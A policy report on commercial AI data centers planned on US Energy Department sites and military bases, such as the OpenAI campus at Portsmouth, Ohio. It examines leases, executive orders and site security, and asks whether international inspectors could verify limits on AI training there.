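# Commercial AI data centers on US Energy Department and military land: would inspectors be let in?

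## How federal land was opened to commercial AI data centers

Since 2025 the United States government has offered land at nuclear sites, national laboratories and military bases to private companies that build data centers for artificial intelligence. One of the biggest projects is in Pike County, Ohio. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it would rent about 8 gigawatts (GW, or billions of watts) of computing capacity there for 20 years. That figure covers "IT power", the power that reaches the computers, and excludes cooling. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center. Some of the land is private. The US Department of Energy controls the rest, where its Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant once enriched uranium for national defense.

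It is unclear whether the campus would count as a private building or a government nuclear site. A fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026) describes a lease of federal land to an SB Energy affiliate for the campus. But SB Energy has told securities regulators that it expects to put most of the buildings on land outside the department's property, the local reporter Salley (2026) found in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*. The distinction would matter in practice if governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI and to inspect one another's data centers. A government that would let foreign inspectors into a warehouse of rented computers might well refuse them entry to a nuclear site.

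### What an AI data center does with its power

A data center is one or more buildings full of computers that store and process information for users elsewhere. In an AI data center, most of that work is developing or running AI models. To develop, or "train", a model, the computers process a huge body of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the model's numerical parameters, called "weights", a little at each step. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips, which matters a great deal for inspectors.

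Some rough arithmetic shows why training takes so much electricity. Engineers count the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that the largest runs had passed by 2025, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. The chip can do about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so the run needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

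or about 8,000 years on a single chip. A company that wants the model in a month needs roughly 100,000 chips. Each draws about 1.3 kilowatts once its share of the server and network is included, which makes 130 megawatts (MW, one million watts) of IT power, and somewhat more in total with cooling. A run ten times larger, finished in the same month on the same chips, would take 1.3 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, but so far companies have mostly put the savings into bigger runs. The chips also have to exchange results constantly during training, so builders prefer to have them on one site, or on a few sites with very fast links between them.

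### Why builders want federal sites

Old uranium enrichment plants are among the few places that can supply hundreds of megawatts at short notice. They used gaseous diffusion, which consumed so much electricity that utilities ran high-voltage lines to the plants. The sites are also large, and some have their own water systems. OpenAI says the developers at Portsmouth are working with the Energy Department to use the site's existing water system.

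Another attraction of federal land is speed. Leasing it at Portsmouth "helps fast-track development", according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). Officials also hope to overcome growing local opposition to data centers, according to a news report excerpted in *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) on the Society of Environmental Journalists' website.

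Many federal sites also already have fences, guards and long experience keeping people out. This is a selling point for a company worried about espionage, because a leading model's weights are a file that a thief could copy. The same security would make it harder to send in inspectors later.

### The orders of 2025

President Biden began the policy on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, when he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Secretaries of Defense and Energy each to find, if possible, at least three sites that companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to produce, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best models at the time. The departments were to choose winning proposals by June 30, 2025. The winners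 were to aim to start construction by January 1, 2026 and to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

Biden required companies to pay all the costs, including a fair market price for the land, and to match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. Applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do on the site and the security measures they proposed. The leases would have added security standards and government evaluations of the models. The winners could own what they built, and a different company could operate it.

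The Trump administration kept the idea of leasing federal land and the 2027 target. On April 3, 2025, the Energy Department named 16 candidate sites and asked data center and energy developers how they would use them (Department of Energy, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country*, 2025). This was a request for information, and no company got a lease from it. The department advertised the sites' existing power equipment and the chance of faster permits for new generation, including nuclear.

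On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Energy Department to use all its legal powers to get privately funded reactors built on its sites, partly to supply AI, with the goal of having the first running within 30 months. He also ordered the department to start a process for designating AI data centers at its facilities, or operated in coordination with them, as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. This proposed defense status went beyond the government's earlier approach, which had mostly been to present itself as a landlord with security requirements.

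Executive Order 14318 followed on July 23, 2025, and it is the one now in force. It revoked Biden's order outright. Its purpose, set out in the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), is to speed up construction by easing federal regulation and to use federal land for data centers. A "data center project" under the order must add more than 100 MW of new electrical load for AI training, inference, simulation or the production of synthetic data. To become a "qualifying project", which opens the way to financial support and faster permits, it needs to meet only one of four tests:

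- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending;
- it adds more than 100 MW of load;
- it protects national security;
- the Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The $500 million threshold hardly matters for data centers, though people often cite it as if it were a requirement. Any data center project large enough to meet the order's definition already passes the 100 MW test. The threshold matters for the other things the order covers, such as transmission lines, gas turbines and chip factories.

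Trump directed the Interior and Energy departments to offer sites on federal land after consulting industry, and gave the Commerce Department a say in which companies get them. He directed the Secretary of Defense to lease suitable military land competitively when the secretary thinks it necessary or desirable, "subject to security and force protection considerations".

The new order drops Biden's conditions on clean power, model evaluations and training plans. Losing the training plans matters most for verification, because they would have given the government a description of each company's intended frontier training before it signed a lease. The new order's tests are based on megawatts and dollars, and a site that only answers chatbot questions can pass them. A register of qualifying projects would therefore not show where frontier training takes place.

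That same July the Department of Energy picked its first four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Portsmouth was not among them, but by March 2026 it had a tenant and had held a groundbreaking ceremony, so development was evidently not limited to those four. In June 2026 the federal Permitting Council (2026) gave the Portsmouth campus in Ohio fast-track status, the first project it had listed in its high-performance computing sector, and described it as a "frontier training AI data center". By September 2026 the Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management, which manages vast areas of public land, had also asked its state directors for possible data center sites, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers*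 (2026). Biden had wanted the bureau's land only for the clean power plants.

### What inspectors would need to see

A verification regime is the set of declarations, monitoring and inspections that parties to an agreement use to check on one another. Each party declares which facilities it has and what they do. Satellites, sensors or seals then provide day-to-day monitoring, and inspectors visit to check whether the declaration is true. Nuclear, chemical and strategic arms treaties all have versions of this. But as of December 2026, no international agreement in force limits AI training or provides for inspections of data centers.

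But if governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, much of the checking could happen from a distance. Satellite pictures show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, from which an analyst can estimate how many chips a site could run. Sales records might show how many chips went in. None of this reveals what the chips are doing. The 100,000 chips in the calculation above could spend a month on a forbidden training run or on answering users' questions, and the electricity bill would look much the same. Training does leave some trace in the power draw, because thousands of chips pause and resume together, but an operator can smooth that out with batteries. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors would probably need something from inside the site: a count of the chips, records of the jobs they ran, or measuring devices on the network.

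Inspectors would also need access to nearly all of the big sites, because one exempt campus with 8 GW of IT power could undo a limit that was followed everywhere else. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that campus could run about 6 million H100s. If all of them could work on one job at the same efficiency, they would finish the 10^26 run in about 11 hours. Real clusters lose efficiency as they grow, so the run would take longer, but even at a tenth of the efficiency it would take less than five days.

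This is why national security exemptions matter so much here. They let a state keep a place, an activity or a piece of information outside a law or an inspection regime. A state with real secrets on a site has good reason to want an exemption, but a state that wanted to cheat would ask for the same thing, and outsiders would struggle to tell the two requests apart.

### Hybrid sites

In this report, a hybrid site is a computing site that combines private ownership or use with government land, control or use. Asking whether such a site is private or government conflates four separate questions: who owns the land, who owns the computers, who uses them, and who controls entry.

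The landowner can write inspection conditions into the lease. The owner of the computers knows how many chips there are and can let someone attach a device to them. Often only the users know what they ran. Whoever controls the gate decides who enters the site. For the Ohio campus, only part of this is public. The land is divided, and the main user will be OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement names SB Energy as owner of the data center and Nvidia as supplier of the computing equipment, but names no owner for the chips.

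The landowner, the chip owner and the chip users can all be different parties, as at an invented site called Juniper Flat. The Energy Department owns the land, which once held a research reactor. An investment fund owns the chips. An AI company rents four fifths of them to train commercial models, and a nuclear weapons laboratory uses the rest for classified simulations in a separate hall. Guards working for the department check badges on the only road in.

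An inspector arrives to check the AI company's training runs. The company is willing to show its records and the fund is willing to have its chips counted, but neither can get the inspector past the guards. The department could let the inspector in, but it has no copy of the company's records and must protect a classified hall next door. If the department then moves its fence so that the commercial hall is outside it, with a new entrance and the developer's own guards, the government still owns the land, and the chips and their users are the same. But the inspector can now reach the door with the developer's permission, unless a law or exemption applies to the land itself.

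## Data centers leased to private companies on Energy Department land

The Energy Department offers land for commercial data centers, and a private company pays for the buildings and power supply, operates both, and clears the site when the lease ends. The department's control over who enters therefore depends mostly on the lease and partly on the law that authorizes it.

### The leasing laws

The department has two main powers to lease land, and Congress wrote neither with data centers in mind. The first, section 7256 of title 42 of the US Code, lets the Energy Secretary lease out land that the department controls but does not currently need, at a facility it is closing or reconfiguring. The lease can last up to ten years, but the secretary can add an option to renew for longer after finding that this would promote national security or the public interest. Tenants can pay in cash or in kind,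 and the rent can be below the market rate. Before signing, the department must ask the federal Environmental Protection Agency or the state's regulator, depending on the site, to agree that the land is safe to lease, and the regulator has 60 days to refuse.

Section 2201 of the same title comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It lists general powers that the department inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission, including the power to lease property in the course of its work under the act. The section sets no ten-year limit and does not require the site to be closing, so it suits a working laboratory or weapons site better. It may also be the only one of the two sections that works for much of the Idaho site, because section 7256 covers only "acquired" land and the government set aside most of the Idaho land from its own holdings.

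Neither law mentions inspectors. But section 7256 leaves the terms of a lease to the secretary's judgment of national security and the public interest, so the department could probably require a tenant to accept inspections without asking Congress. To lease land under that section, the department has to find that it does not need the land, so officials who later called the land essential to national defense would have to explain what had changed. In its announcements about Portsmouth, the department does not name the law it used there.

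The five projects are at very different stages:

| Site | Developer | Tenant | Planned power | Stage | Active nuclear or weapons work on the wider site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy | OpenAI | 8 GW of IT power, from at least 10 GW of generation | Lease on 189 acres; groundbreaking March 2026; first capacity due 2028 | Depleted uranium conversion; small-scale enrichment |
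| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | None named | 1.8 GW | Partnership announced July 2026; completion due 2031 | Depleted uranium conversion |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | None named | 1 GW | Selection for lease talks, July 2026 | Tritium for nuclear warheads |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Open to applicants | Open | Up to applicants | First applications due November 2025 | Test reactors; spent fuel from navy ships |
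| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Open to applicants | Open | Up to applicants | Proposals due December 2025 | Uranium parts for warheads; a national laboratory |

### Portsmouth

Portsmouth is the furthest along, and news reports disagree on some basic facts about it. OpenAI's lease there is for 20 years, according to OpenAI and to SB Energy (2026) in its joint announcement with Nvidia. SB Energy's filing for a planned share sale also gives 20 years, according to an investor newsletter, Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Route 23, Ohio*. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* incorrectly gives the lease as ten years.

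OpenAI is renting buildings from SB Energy, so the ten-year limit in section 7256 does not apply to its lease. The limit could still matter indirectly, because SB Energy has to keep the land under any building on federal property for at least as long as OpenAI rents the building. To do that, SB Energy needs either a renewal option or a lease under the Atomic Energy Act.

Reports also put the size of the campus at either 8 or 10 GW. SB Energy says it and SoftBank plan at least 10 GW of new generation, which will yield 8 GW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses account for some of the difference. Much of the rest is probably spare capacity, since power plants need maintenance and SB Energy has promised to make any excess available to the public grid.

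OpenAI appears to be the intended tenant for the whole campus, though mixing up the two figures makes it look as if a fifth would go to somebody else. Forster (2026), a local reporter, wrote in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that the company would lease "most" of it. But NVIDIA (2026) describes an initial 4.25 GW of IT power and an option on another 3.75 GW, with OpenAI as the customer for all 8 GW. The *SB Energy* page in Baxtel, a commercial directory, lists 17 leases with an OpenAI affiliate, one for each planned building.

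OpenAI therefore looks like the only tenant. In March, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) suggested that the data center might support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security. But all 8 GW are under contract, so government researchers would have to get computing time from OpenAI or wait for an expansion. Either way, classified work on the campus would strengthen a later claim to a national security exemption.

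### How much of the Ohio campus is on federal land

The federal share of the land seems to be small. The Department of Energy said in March that the first phase of development would be on 189 acres of its site. But when SB Energy applied for fast-track status a few months later, it described the whole 10 GW complex as standing on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the site. According to its project notice, *Portsmouth Data Center*, the company asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit for the private property but not with any Energy Department permits.

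*A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reports that a state permit application from the same spring gives a third figure, about 1,016 acres of private land. The state and federal applications probably cover different sets of parcels. A spokesperson told Forster that 10 GW was the total for the private and federal land together, not for each, and that SB Energy had not yet decided how to divide it.

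If the 189 and 2,700 acres are both right, federal land makes up about 6.5% of the total. Counting buildings gives a similar share. The directory Baxtel lists the federal lease, which it dates to February 2026, as the plot for the first of 17 data center buildings, or about 6% of them. Baxtel is not an official source, but its other details hold up fairly well. It says Nvidia is guaranteeing nine of the 17 buildings, and nine seventeenths of the contracted 8,024 MW is about 4.25 GW, the figure Nvidia gives.

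Even if an exemption covered only the federal land, and only one building stood there, the gap in inspections would be serious, because OpenAI could do a very large training run in that building without inspectors seeing it. Dividing 8,024 MW by 17 gives about 470 MW of IT power per building, enough for some 360,000 H100 chips at 1.3 kilowatts each. On the same assumptions as before, those chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about eight days.

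Moving work between buildings would also be easy, because OpenAI will rent all of them, they will use the same make of chip, and fast links over such short distances would be cheap. Inspectors with access to only 16 of the 17 buildings could not rule out a violation on the campus.

### What exists at Portsmouth so far

Satellite pictures taken between October 27 and November 10, 2026 show cleared land near the first two building plots but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, delivered largely over existing power lines, and the rest in stages through 2032. SB Energy had never run a data center when it filed for its IPO in the summer. Its operating assets were about 2.2 GW of solar and battery projects, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

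The county has not signed a final deal either. On November 18, 2026, Pike County's commissioners approved a nonbinding term sheet for a campus of up to 17 buildings on "several thousand acres" at and around the site, with OpenAI as the tenant. The term sheet would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). The company would instead pay about $5.4 million a year per working building, or $1.5 billion in total, including early payments. County officials had finished the term sheet at 1:30 that morning, and their own lawyer told the meeting that no money would come until both sides signed a definitive agreement (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*). The county used the same rate for all 17 buildings, so the term sheet does not show how the campus is split between federal and private land.

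Governments may end up owning more of the power plants than of the data center. SB Energy told investors that it will own and operate the data center but does not expect to own or operate the gas plants. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a SoftBank affiliate is to run 9.2 GW of gas generation for a company that the US Commerce Department and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation would own jointly. The funding is supposed to come from a trade agreement with Japan, but as of November neither financing nor construction of the plants was under way.

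The computers could be in a private building on private land, while a company partly owned by the US government held the records of how much power it supplied to them. Those records are among the few ways inspectors might tell from outside how heavily OpenAI was using the campus, so an agreement would have to cover the power plants as well as the data center.

### Paducah

Paducah is the site most like Portsmouth, with its own gaseous diffusion plant that shut down in 2013. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and announced the result on July 29, 2026. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate a 1.8 GW data center campus, and the power company NextEra Energy will build and own the energy supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion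 and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. It names no tenant, mentions no signed lease and does not specify whether the 1.8 GW is IT power or total power. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract.

Brookfield can describe the buildings and their power supply to inspectors, but only a future tenant would have records of training runs. If the department wanted the tenant to accept inspections, the simplest time to require it would be before Brookfield signed the tenant's contract.

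NextEra plans up to 2.6 GW of battery storage at or near the campus, more than the campus would draw. An operator could use the batteries to hide the power swings of AI training, and would have an ordinary commercial reason for owning so many. Inspectors who measured power only where the site connects to the public grid might learn little. They would learn more from meters between the batteries and the computers, but that would require access inside the fence.

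### Savannah River, Idaho and Oak Ridge

Unlike the two closed enrichment plants, the Savannah River Site has as its landlord the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that runs the nuclear weapons complex. On July 20, 2026, NNSA (2026) chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center. The project would include about 2 GW of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and nuclear energy later. NNSA said this was not a final lease award, since Amentum still had to agree to terms, pass safety and security evaluations, and get other federal approvals. NNSA did not name a tenant.

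It had earlier set aside ten tracts for the project, totaling 3,103 acres, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). That is less than 2% of the site's roughly 310 square miles. NNSA's July announcement does not identify the tract, so a data center could be many miles from the buildings where workers handle tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, or fairly close to them.

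Idaho National Laboratory was the first site for which the Trump administration invited bids. On September 8, 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) offered about 44,000 acres there, far more than at any other site. The first applications were due that November, and developers could submit later ones on a rolling basis. The department gave priority to projects that included new energy sources, such as advanced reactors. At Oak Ridge it offered two parcels and set a deadline of December 1, 2025. One is at the East Tennessee Technology Park, the former site of another gaseous diffusion plant, and the other is next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

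The department had expected to announce its Idaho choice by December 19, 2025. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press story from July, mentions projects at Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River but none at Idaho or Oak Ridge. The story was mainly about Paducah, so the omission is only weak evidence that those two sites were behind.

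The Idaho solicitation still shows what a lease might contain. *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers*, by McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues (2025) at the law firm Holland & Knight, describes three periods: 6 to 18 months for permits, financing and design; one or two years for construction; and an initial operating lease of ten years or more. The department would formally review the project before renewing the lease, giving it a regular chance to add conditions, including inspections, although a tenant with billions of dollars of equipment on the land would presumably want to settle the conditions in advance.

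Developers at Idaho are to pay rent mainly in cash, but applicants may propose in-kind contributions, and McDonald and colleagues note that they may also discuss providing computing resources to the department. Suppose a developer pays part of its rent in computing time and the department gives that time to weapons scientists. The data center would still be commercially owned, but it would have a classified user, and the government would have a reason to keep inspectors out that it did not have when it signed the lease. A lease could prevent this by limiting the department to unclassified work or by requiring its share of the computers to be in a separate building.

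### Closed enrichment plants and working weapons sites

Judged by distance alone, the closed plants at Paducah and Portsmouth seem more sensitive than Savannah River or Idaho. Paducah covers about 3,550 acres (5.5 square miles) and Portsmouth is only slightly larger, so anything built on either site is within a few miles of whatever nuclear work remains. A data center at Savannah River or Idaho could be much further from the nearest nuclear facility.

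But the kind of work the government does nearby matters more than its distance from the data center. At Portsmouth and Paducah, that work is mostly cleanup. Crews at both sites are turning depleted uranium, a leftover from enrichment, into more stable chemical forms. At Portsmouth they had converted the uranium from 4,500 old cylinders, more than a fifth of the site's stock, according to the Department of Energy's *PPPO News Archive*. Inspectors visiting a nearby data center would not need to see this work, and would learn little of military value if they did.

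At Savannah River, by contrast, NNSA maintains part of the current nuclear arsenal. NNSA would worry, in some cases reasonably, about what inspectors might see from the road, pick up with their instruments or learn from the people they met. Oak Ridge has both kinds of land. The technology park is a former enrichment site at the western end of the reservation, while the Y-12 plant at the eastern end makes uranium parts for warheads.

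The Department of Energy still has to guard some of the equipment at the closed enrichment plants until it has destroyed it, because details of the old enrichment technology are classified. It expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065, long after the data center is due to open. Enrichment is also coming back. Centrus Energy started a small set of centrifuges at Portsmouth in 2023, and the department's *Portsmouth Paducah Project Office* links the cleanup at Paducah to "restoring domestic nuclear fuel production".

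So the government could find a security reason to restrict access at any of these sites. At the closed plants, it could usually address the security concern by keeping inspectors on a fixed route to the data center. That might also work at Savannah River, which, like Portsmouth, has hosted international inspectors before. But it would take more preparation there, and an official who wanted to refuse access would have a much stronger argument.

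### Foreign owners

Some foreign companies will have access to these sites anyway. In Ohio, SB Energy has OpenAI and Nvidia as investors, but The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* still describes it as controlled by its Japanese parent, SoftBank. At Paducah, Brookfield is "New York-headquartered", according to the Associated Press. That is true of the asset manager, but its parent company, Brookfield Corporation, is based in Toronto.

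The US government cannot easily object to inspections on the grounds that any foreign presence in these data centers is a threat, because it has invited a Japanese-controlled company to build, own and run the largest of them. Many other outsiders will also need access. OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs, and the finished buildings will need a steady flow of technicians and equipment suppliers. An inspector would be one of many visitors, at least on the private land.

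The precedent is limited, however, because Japan and Canada are close American allies, and an agreement that limited AI training would be most valuable if it also covered China. The Energy Department could accept SoftBank's engineers and still refuse Chinese inspectors, or international inspectors it suspected of reporting to Beijing. Foreign ownership also does not guarantee foreigners entry. SB Energy is based in California and can staff the site with Americans, and the department has its own approval process for foreign nationals who visit its land.

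A building's owner also sees much less than an inspector would need to see. SB Energy's staff will run the power and cooling, so they should know how much electricity each hall uses and could probably estimate the number of chips fairly well. They don't need to see OpenAI's training records or model weights, and OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to keep both from its landlord.

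## Data centers leased to private companies on military bases

The Air Force and the Army are also offering land to data center developers, at more sites than the Energy Department. Between October 2025 and November 2026, they advertised land at at least 19 bases, from Alaska to New Jersey. By late November 2026, neither service appeared to have signed a lease. The difference between their published terms matters for inspections. The Air Force mostly wants rent, while the Army also wants to use the computers.

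### The enhanced use lease

Both services rely on section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, which lets the head of a military department lease out land that the department controls but does not currently need. The services call a long lease of this kind an "enhanced use lease". The land must also be "non-excess", meaning that the base wants to keep it. If an agency has no further use for land, it declares the land excess, and the government can then transfer it to another agency or sell it. The tenant's business also has to be compatible with the base, according to Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska.

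This makes the land's connection to the military closer than at Paducah or Portsmouth, where the Energy Department is mostly cleaning up a closed plant. A military service that has kept land because it may need it again can more plausibly say later that the land matters to national defense.

The law also limits these leases to five years, unless the secretary of the service finds that a longer one will promote national defense or be in the public interest. Any data center lease will need that finding, since no developer would build on a five-year lease. If the secretary based the finding on national defense, the government would have a signed document linking a commercial building to defense before anyone had asked to inspect it.

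By default, the secretary can revoke a lease at any time. The secretary can waive this power after making a similar finding, and a developer's banks would presumably insist on some limit. The draft terms for the Air Force's Alaska sites include termination rights for the government and protections for lenders, according to Sweetspot's summary of the bidding documents, *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson* (2026).

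The tenant must pay at least the fair market value of the lease, whereas the Energy Department can accept less under section 7256. But the tenant can pay in kind, with repairs, new buildings, utilities or "other services" connected with what it does on the land. Computing time from a data center seems to fit that last category, so a tenant could pay under the same law by funding a new gym or by running the Army's AI models.

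### The Air Force's offers

In October 2025 the Air Force offered to lease about 3,100 acres at five bases for private data centers. More than two thirds of the land is at Edwards in California, where the Air Force tests aircraft, according to Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers*. The rest is at Robins in Georgia, Arnold in Tennessee, Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, and Davis-Monthan in Arizona, which has hosted Russian inspectors under arms control treaties. Leases can last up to 50 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

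The developers would own and run the data centers, mainly for commercial customers. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says the Air Force neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use of them. A unit that wanted computing time would negotiate a contract separate from the lease. Rent can be paid in cash or in kind. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* gives examples of in-kind rent, such as gyms and chapels, that are unrelated to computing.

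An Air Force lease would not by itself determine whether the military uses the data center. One or more Air Force units could become customers over 50 years, and outsiders might never hear about a classified contract. An agreement that treated purely commercial sites differently would need to include a way to detect when a site was no longer purely commercial.

Defense One found that the Air Force requires bidders to show that they built three AI data centers in the past three years, each drawing at least 100 MW of new power. SB Energy, a newcomer to data centers, would not have qualified.

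The Air Force planned to choose developers by January 2026, but no company had bid for the land at Arnold by the final deadline of May 29, according to Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal*. The Air Force does not appear to have named a developer at any of the other four bases.

In April 2026 the Air Force made a second offer, of about 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska: Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson and Clear Space Force Station (AFRC's *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*). The land is divided into twelve parcels, each for a single developer. The terms separate landlord and tenant even more clearly than those of the first offer. The Air Force will accept only cash and plans no workloads of its own, according to Sweetspot's summary. Under the notice itself, *RFLP Artificial Intelligence (AI) Data Center Development at Joint Base Elmendorf Richardson*,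 bidders may not count on selling computing or power to the government.

The Air Force extended the Alaska deadline by a month, to June 29. *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026) reported that the data centers were still only proposals in mid-September, and the Air Force does not appear to have chosen anyone since. Herbert's story and other local coverage call them "military data centers", which is misleading because only the land would be military under the published terms.

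### The Army's projects

The Army is further along. In January 2026 it asked for bids to build "commercial data centers" at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, in a notice reposted by SAM Daily (2026). On March 26 it picked two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss. CyrusOne, a data center company owned by KKR and BlackRock funds, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway, where the Army tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons.

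The Army said in March that the deals were not final, and apparently neither base had a signed lease by late November. The Army expects the Fort Bliss data center to start operating in fiscal year 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027, and the one at Dugway in fiscal 2029. That schedule looks optimistic given the apparent lack of leases. Even at Portsmouth, where construction has already begun, no computing is due until 2028.

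Fort Hood and Fort Bragg got no developer in that round. The Army offered land at both again on November 19, 2026, along with land at seven other bases: Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Fort McCoy, Fort Rucker, Pine Bluff Arsenal, and the Blue Grass, Tooele and Sierra depots. The leases would last 25 years, with a possible extension, and bids are due by January 18, 2027 (Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*). A company can propose a power plant alone, but the Army will reject a data center proposed without one.

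The Army would most like a hardened, physically isolated data center campus for Top Secret work, built to a standard called ICD 705, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). Its second preference is large commercial-style AI facilities. American intelligence agencies use ICD 705 for rooms that hold their most sensitive information. The standard covers security features including walls, locks, alarms and control of electronic emissions. People without the right clearance can normally enter these rooms only under escort, after staff have put the secrets out of sight.

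A campus of the first kind would be one of the hardest places in the country for a foreign inspector to enter, even if an investment fund owned the buildings and all the chips. Keeping secret work on a separate campus could make inspections easier elsewhere, because that work wouldn't share a building with commercial training runs. But outsiders would then know of a large data center without knowing how many chips it held or being able to check what they were used for.

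### Rent paid in computing

The Army has been fairly open about wanting to use the computers at Fort Bliss and Dugway itself. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called the two data centers "a critical resource" for its use of AI. The Washington Times (2026) describes the sites as supporting AI on the battlefield. But CyrusOne's chief executive called the Dugway project a "commercially driven development". These descriptions are compatible if most of the site serves paying customers and the Army takes a share as rent.

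The Army apparently plans to receive computing power in return for leasing land to private companies, according to 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), a Chinese news article that draws partly on the Financial Times. In the longer term, the Army wants campuses that combine commercial computing, sensitive military data and on-site power. Its request for bids was less specific, allowing rent in cash, in kind or both, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*.

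The offers compare as follows:

| | Air Force, five bases | Air Force, Alaska | Army, Fort Bliss and Dugway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | About 3,100 acres | About 4,700 acres | About 2,585 acres |
| Rent | Cash or in kind | Cash only | Cash, in kind or both; reportedly computing |
| Military use of the computers | Possible, under a separate contract | None currently intended | Expected |
| Developers | No bids at Arnold; none named elsewhere | None named | Carlyle; CyrusOne |
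| Signed lease, late November 2026 | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |

The amount of computing the Army would get appears to be unpublished. The fair market value rule gives a very rough idea of the minimum. Suppose that the land at Fort Bliss is worth $20,000 an acre and that a fair annual rent is 6% of its value. The rent is then

1,384 × $20,000 × 0.06 = about $1.7 million a year.

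If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, the rent on the land pays for roughly 95 chips. Even if the land is worth ten times as much, its rent pays for fewer than 1,000. These prices are guesses, but the result doesn't depend much on them, because desert land is cheap and AI chips are expensive.

The whole site would have far more chips than that. According to the Chinese article, the investment is about $2 billion per project. The planned investment at Paducah is more than $100 billion for 1.8 GW, or roughly $55 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $2 billion would buy about 36 MW, enough for about 28,000 H100s, which could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half months. But 36 MW would be small for what the Army calls a "hyperscaled" data center, so the $2 billion probably excludes the chips or covers only a first phase. In either case, the finished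 site could be several times larger.

The minimum rent, if paid in computing, would therefore take well under 5% of such a site's computing capacity, and perhaps under 1%. The Army may bargain for much more, since the law sets a minimum rent but no maximum, and a base offers developers other benefits besides land. But even a few hundred chips running classified work would cause inspectors the same trouble as computing rent at Idaho.

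The Army's share of a data center would hinder inspectors less if it were kept separate. If the Army had its own hall, with its own network and entrance, inspectors could check everything else. If it instead had a claim on a percentage of the whole cluster, its jobs could run on any chip on any day, and no part of the building would be reliably free of secrets. The Army is still negotiating the leases, which could specify the arrangement.

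### Moving the fence

Where feasible, the Air Force's policy is to "make every effort" to work with the developer on a new perimeter, so that people can get to the data center without going through base security. Otherwise, anyone working on the data center will have to meet the base's security requirements. At the invented Juniper Flat site, whether an inspector could reach the door depended on whether they had to go through base security.

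With the fence moved, the developer would decide whom to admit. An inspector could drive up on a public road, and a developer that had agreed to inspections in its lease or in a contract with its tenant could let the inspector in.

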